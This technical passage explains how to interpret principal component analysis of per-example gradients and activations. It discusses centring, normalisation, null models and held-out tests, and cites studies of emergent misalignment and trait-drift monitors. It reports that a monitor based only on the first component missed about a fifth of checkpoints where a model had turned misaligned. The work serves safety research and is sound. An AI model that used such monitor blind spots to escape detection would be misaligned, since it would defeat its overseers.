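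The inner product of two stored vectors contains every term of the true inner product, plus cross terms between different weights in the same bucket. The cross terms have random signs, so they average to zero over the choices of signs. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the error in the cosine has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. These properties hold only if all examples share the same buckets and signs, as in the work of Ge and colleagues. They stored the gradient for each large matrix of the language model in 16,384 numbers, which gives an error of about 0.008. One type of feed-forward matrix has 1.9 billion entries across the model's 28 layers, and its sketch has 458,752. A projection of this size preserves strong agreement between examples but can't resolve cosines of a few thousandths.

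### The Fisher matrix and the tangent kernel

Both $G^\top G$ and $K$ have close relatives in the theory of learning, provided that the rows of $G$ are weight gradients. Dividing $G^\top G$ by $N$ gives

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i g_i g_i^\top ,$$

which is the empirical Fisher matrix when the loss is the negative log-probability of the training text. The components of $G$ are its eigenvectors. The Fisher matrix proper measures how quickly the model's predictions change as the weights move, and it uses answers sampled from the model instead of the answers in the dataset. Averaged over the model's own answers, the gradient is exactly zero, because a model's own distribution gives it no reason to change. Averaged over a training set, it is zero only when plain gradient descent has nothing left to learn. A non-zero mean in the empirical version therefore reflects a mismatch between the model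 and the data.

The inner-product matrix $K$ is related to the neural tangent kernel, whose entries are inner products between gradients of the model's outputs. For a model with a single output $f_i$ on example $i$, the chain rule gives

$$K_{ij} = r_i \, r_j \, (\nabla_\theta f_i \cdot \nabla_\theta f_j), \qquad r_i = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f_i} .$$

So $K$ is the tangent kernel with each example weighted by its remaining error. A language model has one output per possible token, and the same relation holds with vectors of errors in place of $r_i$ and $r_j$. A small gradient step on example $j$ alone, with learning rate $\eta$, lowers the loss on example $i$ by about $\eta K_{ij}$. If $K_{ij}$ is negative, a small step on either example raises the loss on the other.

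### What subtracting the mean removes

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the standard method as creating new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. Variance is spread around the mean, so standard PCA replaces each row by its deviation $c_i = g_i - \bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the mean of the rows. Let $C$ be the matrix of deviations. Then

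$$G^\top G = \sum_i (\bar g + c_i)(\bar g + c_i)^\top = N \bar g \bar g^\top + \bar g \Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^\top + \Big(\sum_i c_i\Big) \bar g^\top + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top .$$

The deviations add up to zero, so both middle terms vanish, leaving

$$G^\top G = C^\top C + N \, \bar g \bar g^\top .$$

The matrices analyzed with and without subtracting the mean differ only by a rank-one matrix that points along the mean and whose size is $N$ times the mean's squared length. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) gives the same identity divided by $N$.

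This puts a floor under the share of the uncentred PC1. No direction has a larger share than PC1, so PC1 does at least as well as the direction of the mean, $\bar g / \|\bar g\|$. The identity shows that the squared scores on that direction add up to at least $N \|\bar g\|^2$. Dividing by the total squared length gives

$$f_1 \ge \frac{N \|\bar g\|^2}{\sum_i \|g_i\|^2} = \frac{\text{squared length of the mean}}{\text{mean squared length}} .$$

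If all rows have unit length, the right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself, where the cosine is 1. So if the average cosine between different examples in a set of 200 is 0.3, PC1's share is at least 30%.

In the example with four descent directions, the mean is (3, 0, 0). Its squared length is 9 and the mean squared length is 10, so the floor is 90%, which PC1 attains exactly. Subtracting the mean removes the common push and leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The total squared length falls from 40 to 4, and the second and third axes tie at 50% each. Every other direction in their plane also has a share of 50%, so which one a program reports as PC1 is arbitrary.

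| | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared length | 40 | 4 |
| Shares | 90%, 5%, 5% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| PC1 | The common push | Any direction perpendicular to it |
| Question answered | Which changes do the examples ask for? | How do the examples differ from one another? |

Centring the data requires only $K$, not the long vectors. Honeine shows that the squared length of the mean is the sum of all entries of $K$ divided by $N^2$, which in the example is 144/16 = 9. Each entry of the centred matrix is the original entry minus the mean of its row and the mean of its column, plus the mean of the whole matrix. In the example all these means are 9, so every entry falls by 9, and the eigenvalues become 2, 2, 0 and 0.

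The mean happens to be perpendicular to all the variation in this example, so centring removes one component and leaves the others unchanged. Usually, centring also rotates the remaining components. For instance, the uncentred components of the descent directions (4, −1) and (2, 2) are the two axes, with shares of 80% and 20%. The deviations from the mean are (1, −1.5) and (−1, 1.5), so the centred PC1 lies along the slanted line through them and has a share of 100%.

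The same pair shows that a trend in a scatter plot of uncentred scores may be a product of the method. The products of each example's scores on the two components are −4 and 4, which add up to zero, as they must. Yet the example with the higher score on PC1 has the lower score on the other component, so the scores are perfectly negatively correlated. Oksanen explains in *prcomp(X,center=F)*, a reply on a mailing list for the statistics language R, that components are perpendicular with or without centring, but only centring makes their scores uncorrelated.

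The two spectra can differ only within limits. Cadima and Jolliffe derived exact relations and bounds in *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009), and concluded that the two analyses have more in common than one might suppose. Honeine shows that the eigenvalues interlace, so the largest centred eigenvalue lies between the first and second uncentred ones, the next lies between the second and third, and so on. In the example with four descent directions, the uncentred eigenvalues are 36, 2 and 2, and the centred ones are 2, 2 and 0. If an uncentred analysis finds two strong components, a strong contrast between examples must therefore remain after centring. If it finds only one, centring may leave no strong component.

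Uncentred PCA suits the question of whether training pressure lies in a few directions, because zero has a meaning for gradients. An example with a zero gradient contributes no change to the parameters, and a gradient's distance from zero measures the strength of the example's pressure. In other fields the origin may be arbitrary, as with temperatures in Celsius, and then only differences from the mean are informative. The argument is even clearer for gradient differences, where zero means that the changed training condition had no effect. Grant and colleagues therefore left their gradient differences uncentred to keep the shift that all examples share.

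Compusense's *Investigating control-centred results after uncentred principal component analysis* (2025) also uses uncentred PCA, in its case on taste tests that compare every product with one control. Uncentred PCA of the differences from the control is equivalent to centred PCA of a larger table that also contains each difference with its sign reversed. The reversed copies make the mean zero, so centring changes nothing. They also double every sum of squares, so each component's share of the total stays the same.

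Centred PCA is better for finding groups within a dataset. If half the examples teach harmful answers and half teach harmless ones, but all teach the same format, the uncentred PC1 may mostly reflect the format. Centring removes the shared format and can expose the contrast between the two groups. But it also removes any harmful push common to the whole dataset, so a researcher who centres the gradients of a uniformly "evil" dataset can miss the push towards "evil".

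A large uncentred PC1 can also arise without a shared push, as in the earlier example with a vertical PC1 and a horizontal mean. In the extreme case, half the examples push one way along a line and half push equally hard the other way, so PC1 has a share of 100% even though the batch gradient is zero. As Grant and colleagues note, a concentrated uncentred spectrum doesn't by itself show that the mean dominates. The per-example scores on PC1 show whether the push is shared, because a shared push gives them mostly the same sign. It also helps to report, next to PC1's share, the ratio of the mean gradient's squared length to the mean squared length of the per-example gradients.

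### Long gradients and unit gradients

Each component's share is a fraction of the total squared length, so a few long gradients can determine the result. Suppose one gradient has length 10, 99 others have length 1, and all 100 are perpendicular to each other, so no two examples have any direction in common. The total squared length is 100 + 99 = 199, and PC1 is the direction of the long gradient, with a share of 100/199, or 50.3%. If the researcher first divides each gradient by its length, each of the 100 directions has a share of 1%.

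Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Plain gradient descent averages the gradients at their full lengths, and here the long gradient also accounts for 50.3% of the squared length of the average step. Unscaled rows therefore describe the pressure as plain gradient descent would apply it. Rows of unit length weight every example equally and measure how widely the examples' gradients share a direction. Scaling to unit length also amplifies the tiny gradients of examples that the model already predicts well, and these gradients may be mostly noise.

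Gradient lengths depend partly on choices that have nothing to do with what an example teaches. A loss summed over tokens tends to give longer texts longer gradients, but Liu and colleagues used the mean loss of each sequence. The kind of loss can matter even more. Ge and colleagues trained their model to restore shuffled images, either by drawing the correct image or by writing down the order of the pieces. For one set of weights in the original model, the average gradient length was 16.95 for drawing and 8.89 for writing. If lengths varied little within each group, the drawing examples would account for nearly four fifths of the total squared length in an unscaled matrix with equal numbers of both. After training on 30,000 drawing examples, the averages were 0.01 and 2.18, so the drawing examples would have almost no influence on the components.

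For their PCA, Ge and colleagues scaled every row to unit length and gave each combination of task and loss the same total weight. Wang and colleagues kept the original lengths because they wanted the spectrum to reflect the relative sizes of the dialects' gradients as well as their directions. If PCA gives different results with and without scaling, the researcher should look at the longest gradients, since a few unusual examples may be causing the difference.

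Grant and colleagues instead divide the whole matrix $G$ by one number, its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the total squared length. This scales every $\sigma_k$ equally, so the shares and the components don't change, and a long gradient is as dominant as before. The division does remove the total size of the change. Two defences can therefore have identical normalised spectra even if one shifts the gradients ten times as far as the other, so a comparison of defences also needs the norms.

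### The sign of a component

Replacing both $u_k$ and $v_k$ by their negatives leaves the product $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ unchanged, so both choices are valid decompositions of $G$, and which one a program returns depends on the algorithm. Stacking gradients instead of descent directions flips the sign of the scores relative to the components, but doesn't change the shares or the lines along which the components lie. The sign of one example's score on a component has no meaning until someone fixes the component's direction, though it is always meaningful that two examples have scores of opposite sign.

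Grant and colleagues fix it with the "evil" persona vector $d$. If a component has a negative cosine with $d$, they reverse it:

$$v_k \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(v_k \cdot d) \, v_k .$$

This makes results comparable between runs, but the reported cosine with $d$ can no longer be negative. It measures how closely the component's line matches the persona vector's line, not which way the examples push along the component. Even a random component gets a slightly positive cosine. Suppose a defence changes every descent direction by (−3, 0), and the behavioural direction is (1, 0). PC1 becomes (1, 0), and its cosine with the behavioural direction is 1, although the defence has shifted the training pressure away from the behaviour in every example.

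The lost information is in the scores, which are all −3 here. When the component points towards the behaviour, a negative mean score shows that the average row points away from the behaviour. Grant and colleagues' method includes a score for every example, so it allows this check. The convention also preserves some relative signs. Once a component points towards "evil", its cosine with a vector for another trait, such as sycophancy, can still be negative. But if the cosine with "evil" is close to zero, a tiny change in the data can reverse the component and all its scores.

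An alternative is to orient each component so that its mean score is positive. A negative cosine with the behavioural direction then means that, along this component, the average example pushes away from the behaviour. This convention fails when the mean score is close to zero, as it is for the vertical component of (3, 4) and (3, −4). These examples push in opposite vertical directions, so neither orientation describes the group as a whole.

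## How much explained share counts as concentration

In any gradient matrix, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for at least the average component's share of the squared length. With 50 examples, that is at least 2%, even if no two examples have anything in common. Whether 10% or 60% counts as concentration depends on how a researcher summarises the spectrum and on how large PC1's share would be if the examples had no direction in common.

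### Six measures of the same spectrum

Let $f_1 \ge f_2 \ge \dots$ be the explained shares. The simplest measure is $f_1$ itself. The ratio $f_1/f_2$ shows how far PC1 stands out from the next component. Another common measure is the number of components needed to reach a chosen total $q$, usually 90%, 95% or 99%:

$$k_q = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{j \le k} f_j \ge q\Big\} .$$

The other three turn the spectrum into an effective number of directions. They are the participation ratio, the entropy-based effective rank and the stable rank:

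$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_k f_k^2}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k f_k \ln f_k\Big), \qquad \text{srank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{f_1} .$$

If $m$ directions have equal shares and all others have none, all three measures equal $m$. They can differ widely when a spectrum has a large head and a long tail, for example when PC1 carries 60% of the squared length and 200 further components carry 0.2% each.

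| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| PC1 share | 60% |
| Ratio of PC1's share to PC2's | 300 |
| Stable rank | 1.7 |
| Participation ratio | 2.8 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 16.3 |
| Components to reach 90% | 151 |
| Components to reach 95% | 176 |
| Components to reach 99% | 196 |

The participation ratio gives fewer than three directions, while the 90% count gives 151. Both values are correct. The participation ratio squares each share, so the small components, at 0.2% each, hardly affect it even though together they hold 40% of the squared length. The 90% count includes 150 of them because PC1 holds only 60%. One paper could describe this matrix as nearly one-dimensional and another could describe it as spread over 150 dimensions. Shares are also proportional to squared singular values, so PC1's share is 300 times that of a small component, but its singular value is only about 17 times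 as large.

When PC1 is large, the participation ratio adds little to it. The sum of squared shares is at least $f_1^2$ and at most $f_1$, so the participation ratio lies between $1/f_1$ and $1/f_1^2$. For a PC1 share of 60%, that is between 1.7 and 2.8, whatever the tail looks like. The participation ratio is more informative when no component dominates, and for gradients of unit length it has a simple meaning. The entries of the inner-product matrix $K$ are then cosines, and

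$$\text{PR} = \frac{N^2}{\sum_{i,j} \cos^2(g_i, g_j)} ,$$

which is one divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each gradient paired with itself.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the participation ratio on centred activations. They gave 1,000 persona prompts to three versions of Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. The insecure version's activations spanned fewer effective dimensions than those of the other two, most clearly in the final layers. The participation ratio can never exceed the number of vectors, so a value from 100 examples isn't comparable with one from 1,000, but all three versions here received the same number of prompts.

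### The share that noise alone produces

A matrix with $N$ rows has at most $N$ components with a nonzero share, or $N-1$ after centring, however many dimensions the vectors have. For example, 200 vectors in 3,584 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Qwen2.5-7B, give at most 200 nonzero shares. The largest 180 of these always add up to at least 90%, so finding that 180 of 3,584 directions carry 90% of the squared length is not evidence of concentration.

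The weakest null model is isotropic noise, in which every coordinate of every vector is independent and has the same variance. For large matrices of this kind, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of the shares:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(1 - \sqrt{N/D}\Big)^2 \le f_k \le \frac{1}{N}\Big(1 + \sqrt{N/D}\Big)^2 .$$

With $N = 200$ and $D = 3{,}584$, $\sqrt{N/D}$ is 0.236, so the shares expected from noise run from 0.29% to about 0.76%. The largest, PC1's, is one and a half times the average of 0.5%, and the participation ratio is about 189. A PC1 share of 5% would be modest for a matrix with 20 rows, where the average is also 5%, but here it is more than six times the PC1 share expected from noise.

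Now give the vectors something in common. Let every gradient have unit length, with a component of length $a$ along one fixed direction and independent noise for the rest. One might expect PC1 to turn gradually towards the shared direction as $a$ grows from zero. Instead there is a threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, established this kind of transition for complex Gaussian data. In pure noise the largest eigenvalue converges to the upper edge of the noise spectrum, and a weak shared direction leaves it there. For the gradients in this example, PC1 separates from the noise only if

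$$\frac{a^2}{1 - a^2} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N D}} ,$$

which means that $a$ must exceed about 0.034. Below this, PC1 is almost unrelated to the shared direction, and no inspection of its share will reveal that the direction exists. More examples lower the threshold, but slowly: four times as many examples halve the squared length that the shared component needs.

| Length of the common component | PC1 share | Cosine of PC1 with the true direction |
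|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.76% | near 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 1.5% | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 0.96 |

The floor on the uncentred PC1 share is a quick check on the last row. Averaging 200 gradients leaves the squared length of the common component at 0.0625 and shrinks that of the noise from 0.9375 to 0.9375/200, or 0.0047. The mean therefore has a squared length of 0.0672, so PC1's share is at least 6.7%. The cosine between the mean and the true direction is $0.25/\sqrt{0.0672}$, or 0.96, which matches the value for PC1.

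A direction with a share of only 6.7% can thus be real, and PC1 can recover it almost exactly. The participation ratio for these gradients is still about 109, although they share only one direction. A direction with a small share can also be important in training. Here the noise mostly cancels when the gradients are averaged, so the common component accounts for 93% of the squared length of a plain gradient step on all 200 examples.

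### Permutations and sign flips

The coordinates of real gradients differ greatly in size, so isotropic noise describes them poorly. Parallel analysis scrambles the data itself, which avoids having to describe the noise. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) describes the classic version. The researcher shuffles the entries of each column separately, computes the singular values of the shuffled matrix, and repeats this many times. A component is kept if its singular value exceeds a chosen quantile of the shuffled ones, such as the 95th percentile. Shuffling preserves each coordinate's values but breaks the relations between coordinates.

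Shuffling within columns also preserves each column's mean, so this null is suitable only for centred data. In the example with a common component of 0.25, every shuffled matrix has the same mean vector as the original. Its PC1 therefore also has a share of at least 6.7%, and the test fails to detect the real shared direction.

Shuffling has the opposite problem when some entries are noisier than others. Hong and colleagues show a data matrix with one real component and uneven noise, for which shuffling selects eleven components. Per-example gradients are uneven in the same way when their lengths differ. Suppose that the earlier 100 perpendicular gradients, one of length 10 and the others of length 1, are each spread over all 3,584 coordinates. PC1 has a share of 50.3%, all of it due to the long gradient. Shuffling scatters that gradient's entries over all 100 rows, so the rows have similar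 lengths and the PC1 share drops to between 1% and 2%. The comparison therefore counts the long gradient as a significant component, although it has nothing in common with any other example.

Hong and colleagues therefore propose random sign flips. Each entry keeps its position and size, but its sign changes with probability one half. A long gradient stays long, so in the example above the null's PC1 share is also at least 50.3%, and the component no longer looks significant. Unlike shuffling, sign flips also break up a common component, so they work for uncentred data. With the common component of 0.25, spread over many coordinates, they reduce the PC1 share from 6.7% to about 0.76%.

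The method also has an exact bound on false positives. Suppose a researcher accepts a component only when its singular value exceeds the largest one across all $T$ flipped matrices. If there is no signal, the chance of accepting any component is at most $1/(T+1)$, so 19 flipped matrices are enough for a 5% error rate. Hong and colleagues recommend comparing every component with the largest flipped singular value, rather than the one of the same rank, when selecting too many components would be a serious problem.

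The guarantee assumes that the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, but independence is doubtful for gradients. The backward signal for every example passes through the same later layers, which can make some coordinates rise and fall together whatever the text. Random sign flips destroy these correlations too, so a component can explain a larger share than the null just because of the shared layers. The sign-flip test can also miss a real push along a single coordinate. In the earlier set of four examples, every descent direction has a 3 in the first coordinate. After random flips, each of these entries is 3 or −3 and its square is unchanged, so the null's PC1 share is still at least 90%.

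A different test randomly flips the signs of whole gradients. This leaves $G^\top G$ and all the shares unchanged, because $(-g_i)(-g_i)^\top = g_i g_i^\top$, but changes the mean. In the example with the common component, the squared length of the mean is 0.0672, compared with an average of 0.005 after random flips. This shows that the examples push the same way along the shared direction. All of these tests treat the rows as separate draws. Weights recorded at successive training steps need a random walk as the null, because each position starts from the previous one.

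### When a few coordinates or tokens dominate

Suppose one coordinate holds 30% of the squared length of every unit gradient, but its sign varies at random across examples. PC1 will have a share of about 30%, roughly 40 times the level for isotropic noise, even though the examples don't push the model in a common direction. The high share shows that the coordinates don't have equal variance, but there was no reason to expect that they did.

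Language models do have coordinates this uneven. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran PCA on the activations of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the middle layers, PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B). They attribute this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Earlier work connects these values with attention sinks, tokens that draw attention largely regardless of the text's content. Content can therefore vary a great deal along other directions in such a layer even when PC1 explains 97% of the variance.

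PC1's dominance can come from a single token. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position of every sequence, PC1's share in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% to 3%. But the same step left Qwen-2.5-7B at 99.7%, so discarding the first token doesn't always remove the dominance.

A dominant component can also hide how poorly an analysis captures everything else. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation from a small number of learned directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B their reconstructions explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside PC1. If the reconstruction is nearly perfect along PC1, the missing fraction elsewhere is approximately

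$$\text{missing outside PC1} \approx \frac{\text{missing overall}}{1 - f_1} .$$

The same arithmetic applies to a matrix of gradients. If one uninteresting component holds 97% of the squared length, a set of components that retains 99% in total can miss a third of the remaining 3%.

These measurements describe activations, and activation gradients need not have the same pattern. Large activations affect weight gradients more directly, because computing those gradients involves multiplying by the layer's inputs. If the same few input entries are enormous in every example, the gradients will have large entries in the corresponding columns.

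Shared text can have a similar effect. Suppose every training sequence begins with the same 20 tokens of a chat template, and the loss includes them. A model that reads from left to right makes the same predictions for these tokens in every example, so with a summed loss they add the same vector to every example's weight gradient. If this vector is large and spread over many coordinates, the explained share will exceed both the isotropic-noise and sign-flip baselines. The gradients do share this component, but it is unrelated to the behaviour that the answers teach. A researcher can detect such cases by recomputing the spectrum without the largest coordinates or without the shared tokens, and reporting the explained share before and after the removal.

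### Testing the components on new gradients

PCA chooses its directions to fit the gradients in the matrix, including their noise. A stricter test fits the components on one part of the examples and measures how much of the remaining gradients they retain. If the columns of $P$ are the components from the first part, the held-out energy is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{held out}} \|P^\top g_i\|^2}{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{held out}} \|g_i\|^2} .$$

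Measuring PC1's share on held-out gradients removes whatever it gained by fitting accidents of the sample. For 200 vectors of isotropic noise in 3,584 dimensions, all the components together retain 100% of the squared length within the sample, but only 200/3,584, or 5.6%, of the squared length of a new noise vector. PC1's share falls from 0.76% to 1/3,584, or 0.03%. With the common component of 0.25, PC1's share falls only from 6.7% to 5.8%, because new gradients share that direction.

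Ge and colleagues applied this test to the unit-length gradients of their image model, without centring them. They used six tasks, each in two forms, one answered with an image and the other with text, and divided the examples into five parts. They ran PCA on 4,800 gradients from four of the parts and held out the fifth. Both forms of an example went in the same part, so that no example had one form in the fitted set and the other in the held-out set. For each group of weights, they kept the fewest components that accounted for 99% of the squared length.

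The gradients for the normalisation weights before the attention blocks have 100,352 entries, but 186 to 190 components retained 98.67% to 98.71% of their energy on held-out examples. This is strong evidence that these gradients lie in a small shared subspace, at least within the six tasks. The held-out examples came from the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the components would cover gradients from a new task.

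Gradients for the other weights were less concentrated. For the feed-forward weights of the image encoder, meeting the same 99% criterion took between 4,213 and 4,505 components out of a possible 4,800. If every component had explained an equal share, it would have taken 4,752. The feed-forward weights of the language model fell in between, at 1,555 to 1,795. Whether training pressure is concentrated can therefore depend on which weights are measured, even in the same model and on the same examples. The reported held-out energy covers only the normalisation weights, where the concentration was strongest.

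Ge and colleagues also adjusted their cosines for the number of effective directions. Cosines between random vectors tend to shrink with the square root of the dimension, so a cosine of 0.2 is more surprising among 1,000 effective directions than among 10. They multiplied each cosine by the square root of the participation ratio, computed after projecting the gradients onto the retained components. This makes cosines more comparable across groups of weights with different spectra.

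Held-out energy can't rule out a cause present in both the fitted and held-out data. The gradient for a normalisation weight is the backward signal multiplied by the normalised activation in that coordinate, summed over tokens. If a few coordinates have massive activations in every example, they could concentrate these gradients equally in both parts.

### Randomised drift and matched neutral data

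Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a dominant component against several alternative explanations. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They analyzed changes in activations rather than gradients. For each fine-tuning run, they measured how the model's mean activation on 115 neutral prompts shifted, then projected that shift onto seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Four models, four datasets and three random seeds gave 48 vectors of seven numbers each. The first principal component (PC1) explained 78.6% of the variance across these vectors.

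If the seven coordinates were independent and equally variable, each would carry about 14%, but the trait directions overlap. Suppose two trait directions have a cosine of 0.6, and a model drifts equally often in all directions. A drift towards one trait then usually registers on the other as well, and the leading component of the two coordinates explains 80% of the variance instead of 50%. Nghiem and colleagues corrected for this by whitening, which multiplies the drift by the inverse square root of the matrix of cosines between the traits:

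$$\tilde{\Delta} = M^{-1/2} \Delta .$$

After whitening, PC1 still explained 67.2% to 98.3% of the variance within individual models. For all 48 vectors together, its share fell to 56.9%, so overlap between the traits may account for a good part of the headline figure.

Nghiem and colleagues also built a null from random drift. In each of 1,000 rounds, they replaced every run's drift with a random direction of the same length in the full activation space and projected it onto the same seven traits. The 95th percentile of PC1's share was 54.5%. The observed 78.6% is well above this, but taking 14% as the chance level would greatly overestimate how unusual it was. They report this null only for unwhitened drift, so there is no matching chance level for the 56.9%.

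In the full activation space, rather than the trait coordinates, PC1 explained 36.9% to 77.9% of the drift within each model, compared with 95th percentiles of 12.8% to 24.2% for random drift. The random drifts were unrelated across a model's twelve runs, but the real runs used three seeds for each of four datasets. If the seeds for one dataset produce nearly the same drift, there are only about four different vectors. PC1 would then explain at least a quarter of the variance, even if the four were perpendicular and equally long. Some of the margin over random drift may therefore come from repeating each dataset rather than from anything the datasets share. The trait coordinates give better evidence for a shared direction, because leaving out any one dataset hardly changed PC1 there (its cosine with the original was at least 0.989).

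To show that the shared direction belongs to harmful training, we need a comparison with harmless training that is otherwise the same, which none of these controls provides. Nghiem and colleagues took dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a benign answer to each question. They fine-tuned four models on each version, with three seeds. Models trained on the dangerous answers gave misaligned responses 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.46% for those trained on the benign answers. Both versions nevertheless produced drift along PC1. The benign drift was 72% as large as the dangerous drift in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen. A component can therefore pass tests against random drift and overlapping traits and still mostly reflect the effect of fine-tuning on answers to these questions, whether dangerous or benign.

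PC1's share of the variance was also a poor measure of how much useful information PC1 carried. A monitor that used only the magnitude of drift along PC1 missed 18.9% of the checkpoints at which a model had become misaligned, while a monitor that used all seven coordinates missed 1.8%. The remaining fifth of the variance contained much of the information that distinguished dangerous runs from safe ones.

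For a gradient matrix, the equivalent control is a second matrix from neutral answers to the same questions, with the same number of examples, template and loss. Two matrices can be equally concentrated along different directions, so besides comparing their PC1 shares, the researcher should measure how much of the neutral gradients' squared length lies along the harmful gradients' PC1, and whether the two sets of scores have the same sign. Suppose the harmful gradients' PC1 holds 40% of their squared length. If it also holds 35% of the neutral gradients' squared length, with scores of the same sign, most of the shared push probably comes from the questions, the template or the style of the answers. If it holds only 1%, the push depends on what the harmful answers contain. Grant and colleagues make a related comparison using gradient differences within each example, and describe the change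 as concentrated for steering and more diffuse for inoculation prompts.

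## Whether concentrated gradients mean that learning stays in a small subspace

A gradient matrix describes a model at one moment, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change after each one. A dominant component at the start therefore doesn't show that the model will keep moving along it. Papers on this question describe four different objects as low-dimensional.

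| Object | What it contains | When it counts as low-dimensional |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example gradients | One vector per example, at fixed weights | A few components hold most of the squared length |
| Batch gradient | One vector, at fixed weights | It lies mostly along the few directions where the loss curves most |
| Path of the weights | One vector per saved training step | A few components explain most of the movement |
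| Final weight change | Finished weights minus starting weights | The change to each weight matrix has low rank |

Low-rank adapters guarantee a low-dimensional final change, whatever the gradients look like. For example, the change a rank-16 adapter makes to a weight matrix has rank at most 16.

Training can move the weights along a single line even when the per-example gradients span many dimensions. Suppose 100 examples come in 50 pairs, and each example's descent direction has a component of 1 along an axis shared by all the examples. Each pair also has its own axis, along which one example has a component of 10 and the other has −10. The gradient matrix then has 51 principal components with nonzero shares of the total squared gradient length. The 50 pair axes have about 2% each, and the shared axis has the smallest share, about 1%. If the gradients stay the same during training, gradient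 descent on all the examples moves the weights in a straight line along the shared axis, because the components along each pair's axis cancel.

Gradients can also be concentrated at every step while learning spans many dimensions. Suppose all examples share a descent direction at each step, but every ten steps this direction turns to a new axis perpendicular to all the earlier ones. PC1 has a share of 100% in every snapshot, yet after 500 steps the path spans 50 dimensions.

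### The original claim

The best-known claim that learning stays in a small subspace concerns the batch gradient and the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss along it. The loss

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2)$$

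has the gradient $(1000x, y)$, a curvature of 1,000 along $x$ and a curvature of 1 along $y$. It resembles a narrow valley with steep walls in the $x$ direction and a floor that slopes gently along $y$.

In networks that sort inputs into $k$ classes, earlier work had found about $k$ eigenvalues far larger than all the others. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient $g$ lies in the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors:

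$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\|g_{\text{top}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2} .$$

The researchers trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Both datasets have ten classes. The networks learned by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch at each step, but the researchers computed the gradient and the Hessian on the entire training set. The fraction of the gradient that lay in ten directions started small and soon rose close to 1. The MNIST network has about 90,000 weights, so ten of about 90,000 possible directions held nearly all of its gradient.

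Gur-Ari and colleagues also found that the top subspace changed little after about the first 100 steps, although the eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The subspace of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. They argued that learning may happen mostly in the top subspace. A small gradient step lowers the loss by about $\eta \|g\|^2$, so if $g_{\text{top}}$ is nearly equal to $g$, a step along $g_{\text{top}}$ alone should lower the loss almost as much. They noted that this argument assumes the loss is close to linear over the length of a step. They didn't test the argument by training a network inside the subspace.

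### Training with the steep directions removed

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) ran that test in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They first trained networks with ordinary SGD until the gradient was well aligned with the top subspace, which they call the dominant subspace. From that point, they continued in separate runs with ordinary SGD, Dom-SGD and Bulk-SGD. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each step inside the dominant subspace, and Bulk-SGD keeps only the part outside it. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

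They switched when a running average of $\|g_{\text{top}}\| / \|g\|$ passed 0.95. This is a ratio of lengths, so the dominant subspace then held about 90% of the gradient's squared length. The main experiments used a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment, all with a batch size of 50.

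Dom-SGD stopped lowering the training loss in all three networks, and over long runs the loss slowly rose. Bulk-SGD lowered it as effectively as ordinary SGD, even though it discarded most of every step. The networks still had much to learn at the switch, when the convolutional network classified about 53% of its training images correctly and the transformer about 69% of its sentences. Under Dom-SGD the weights soon stopped moving away from where they were at the switch, while under Bulk-SGD they moved away about as fast as under ordinary SGD.

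The randomness of the batches caused the alignment. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to gradient descent on the full training set, the alignment quickly fell to nearly zero. It returned just as quickly when they switched from full-batch gradient descent to SGD. With the same starting weights and a small learning rate, the two methods followed nearly the same path, even though their gradients pointed in very different directions.

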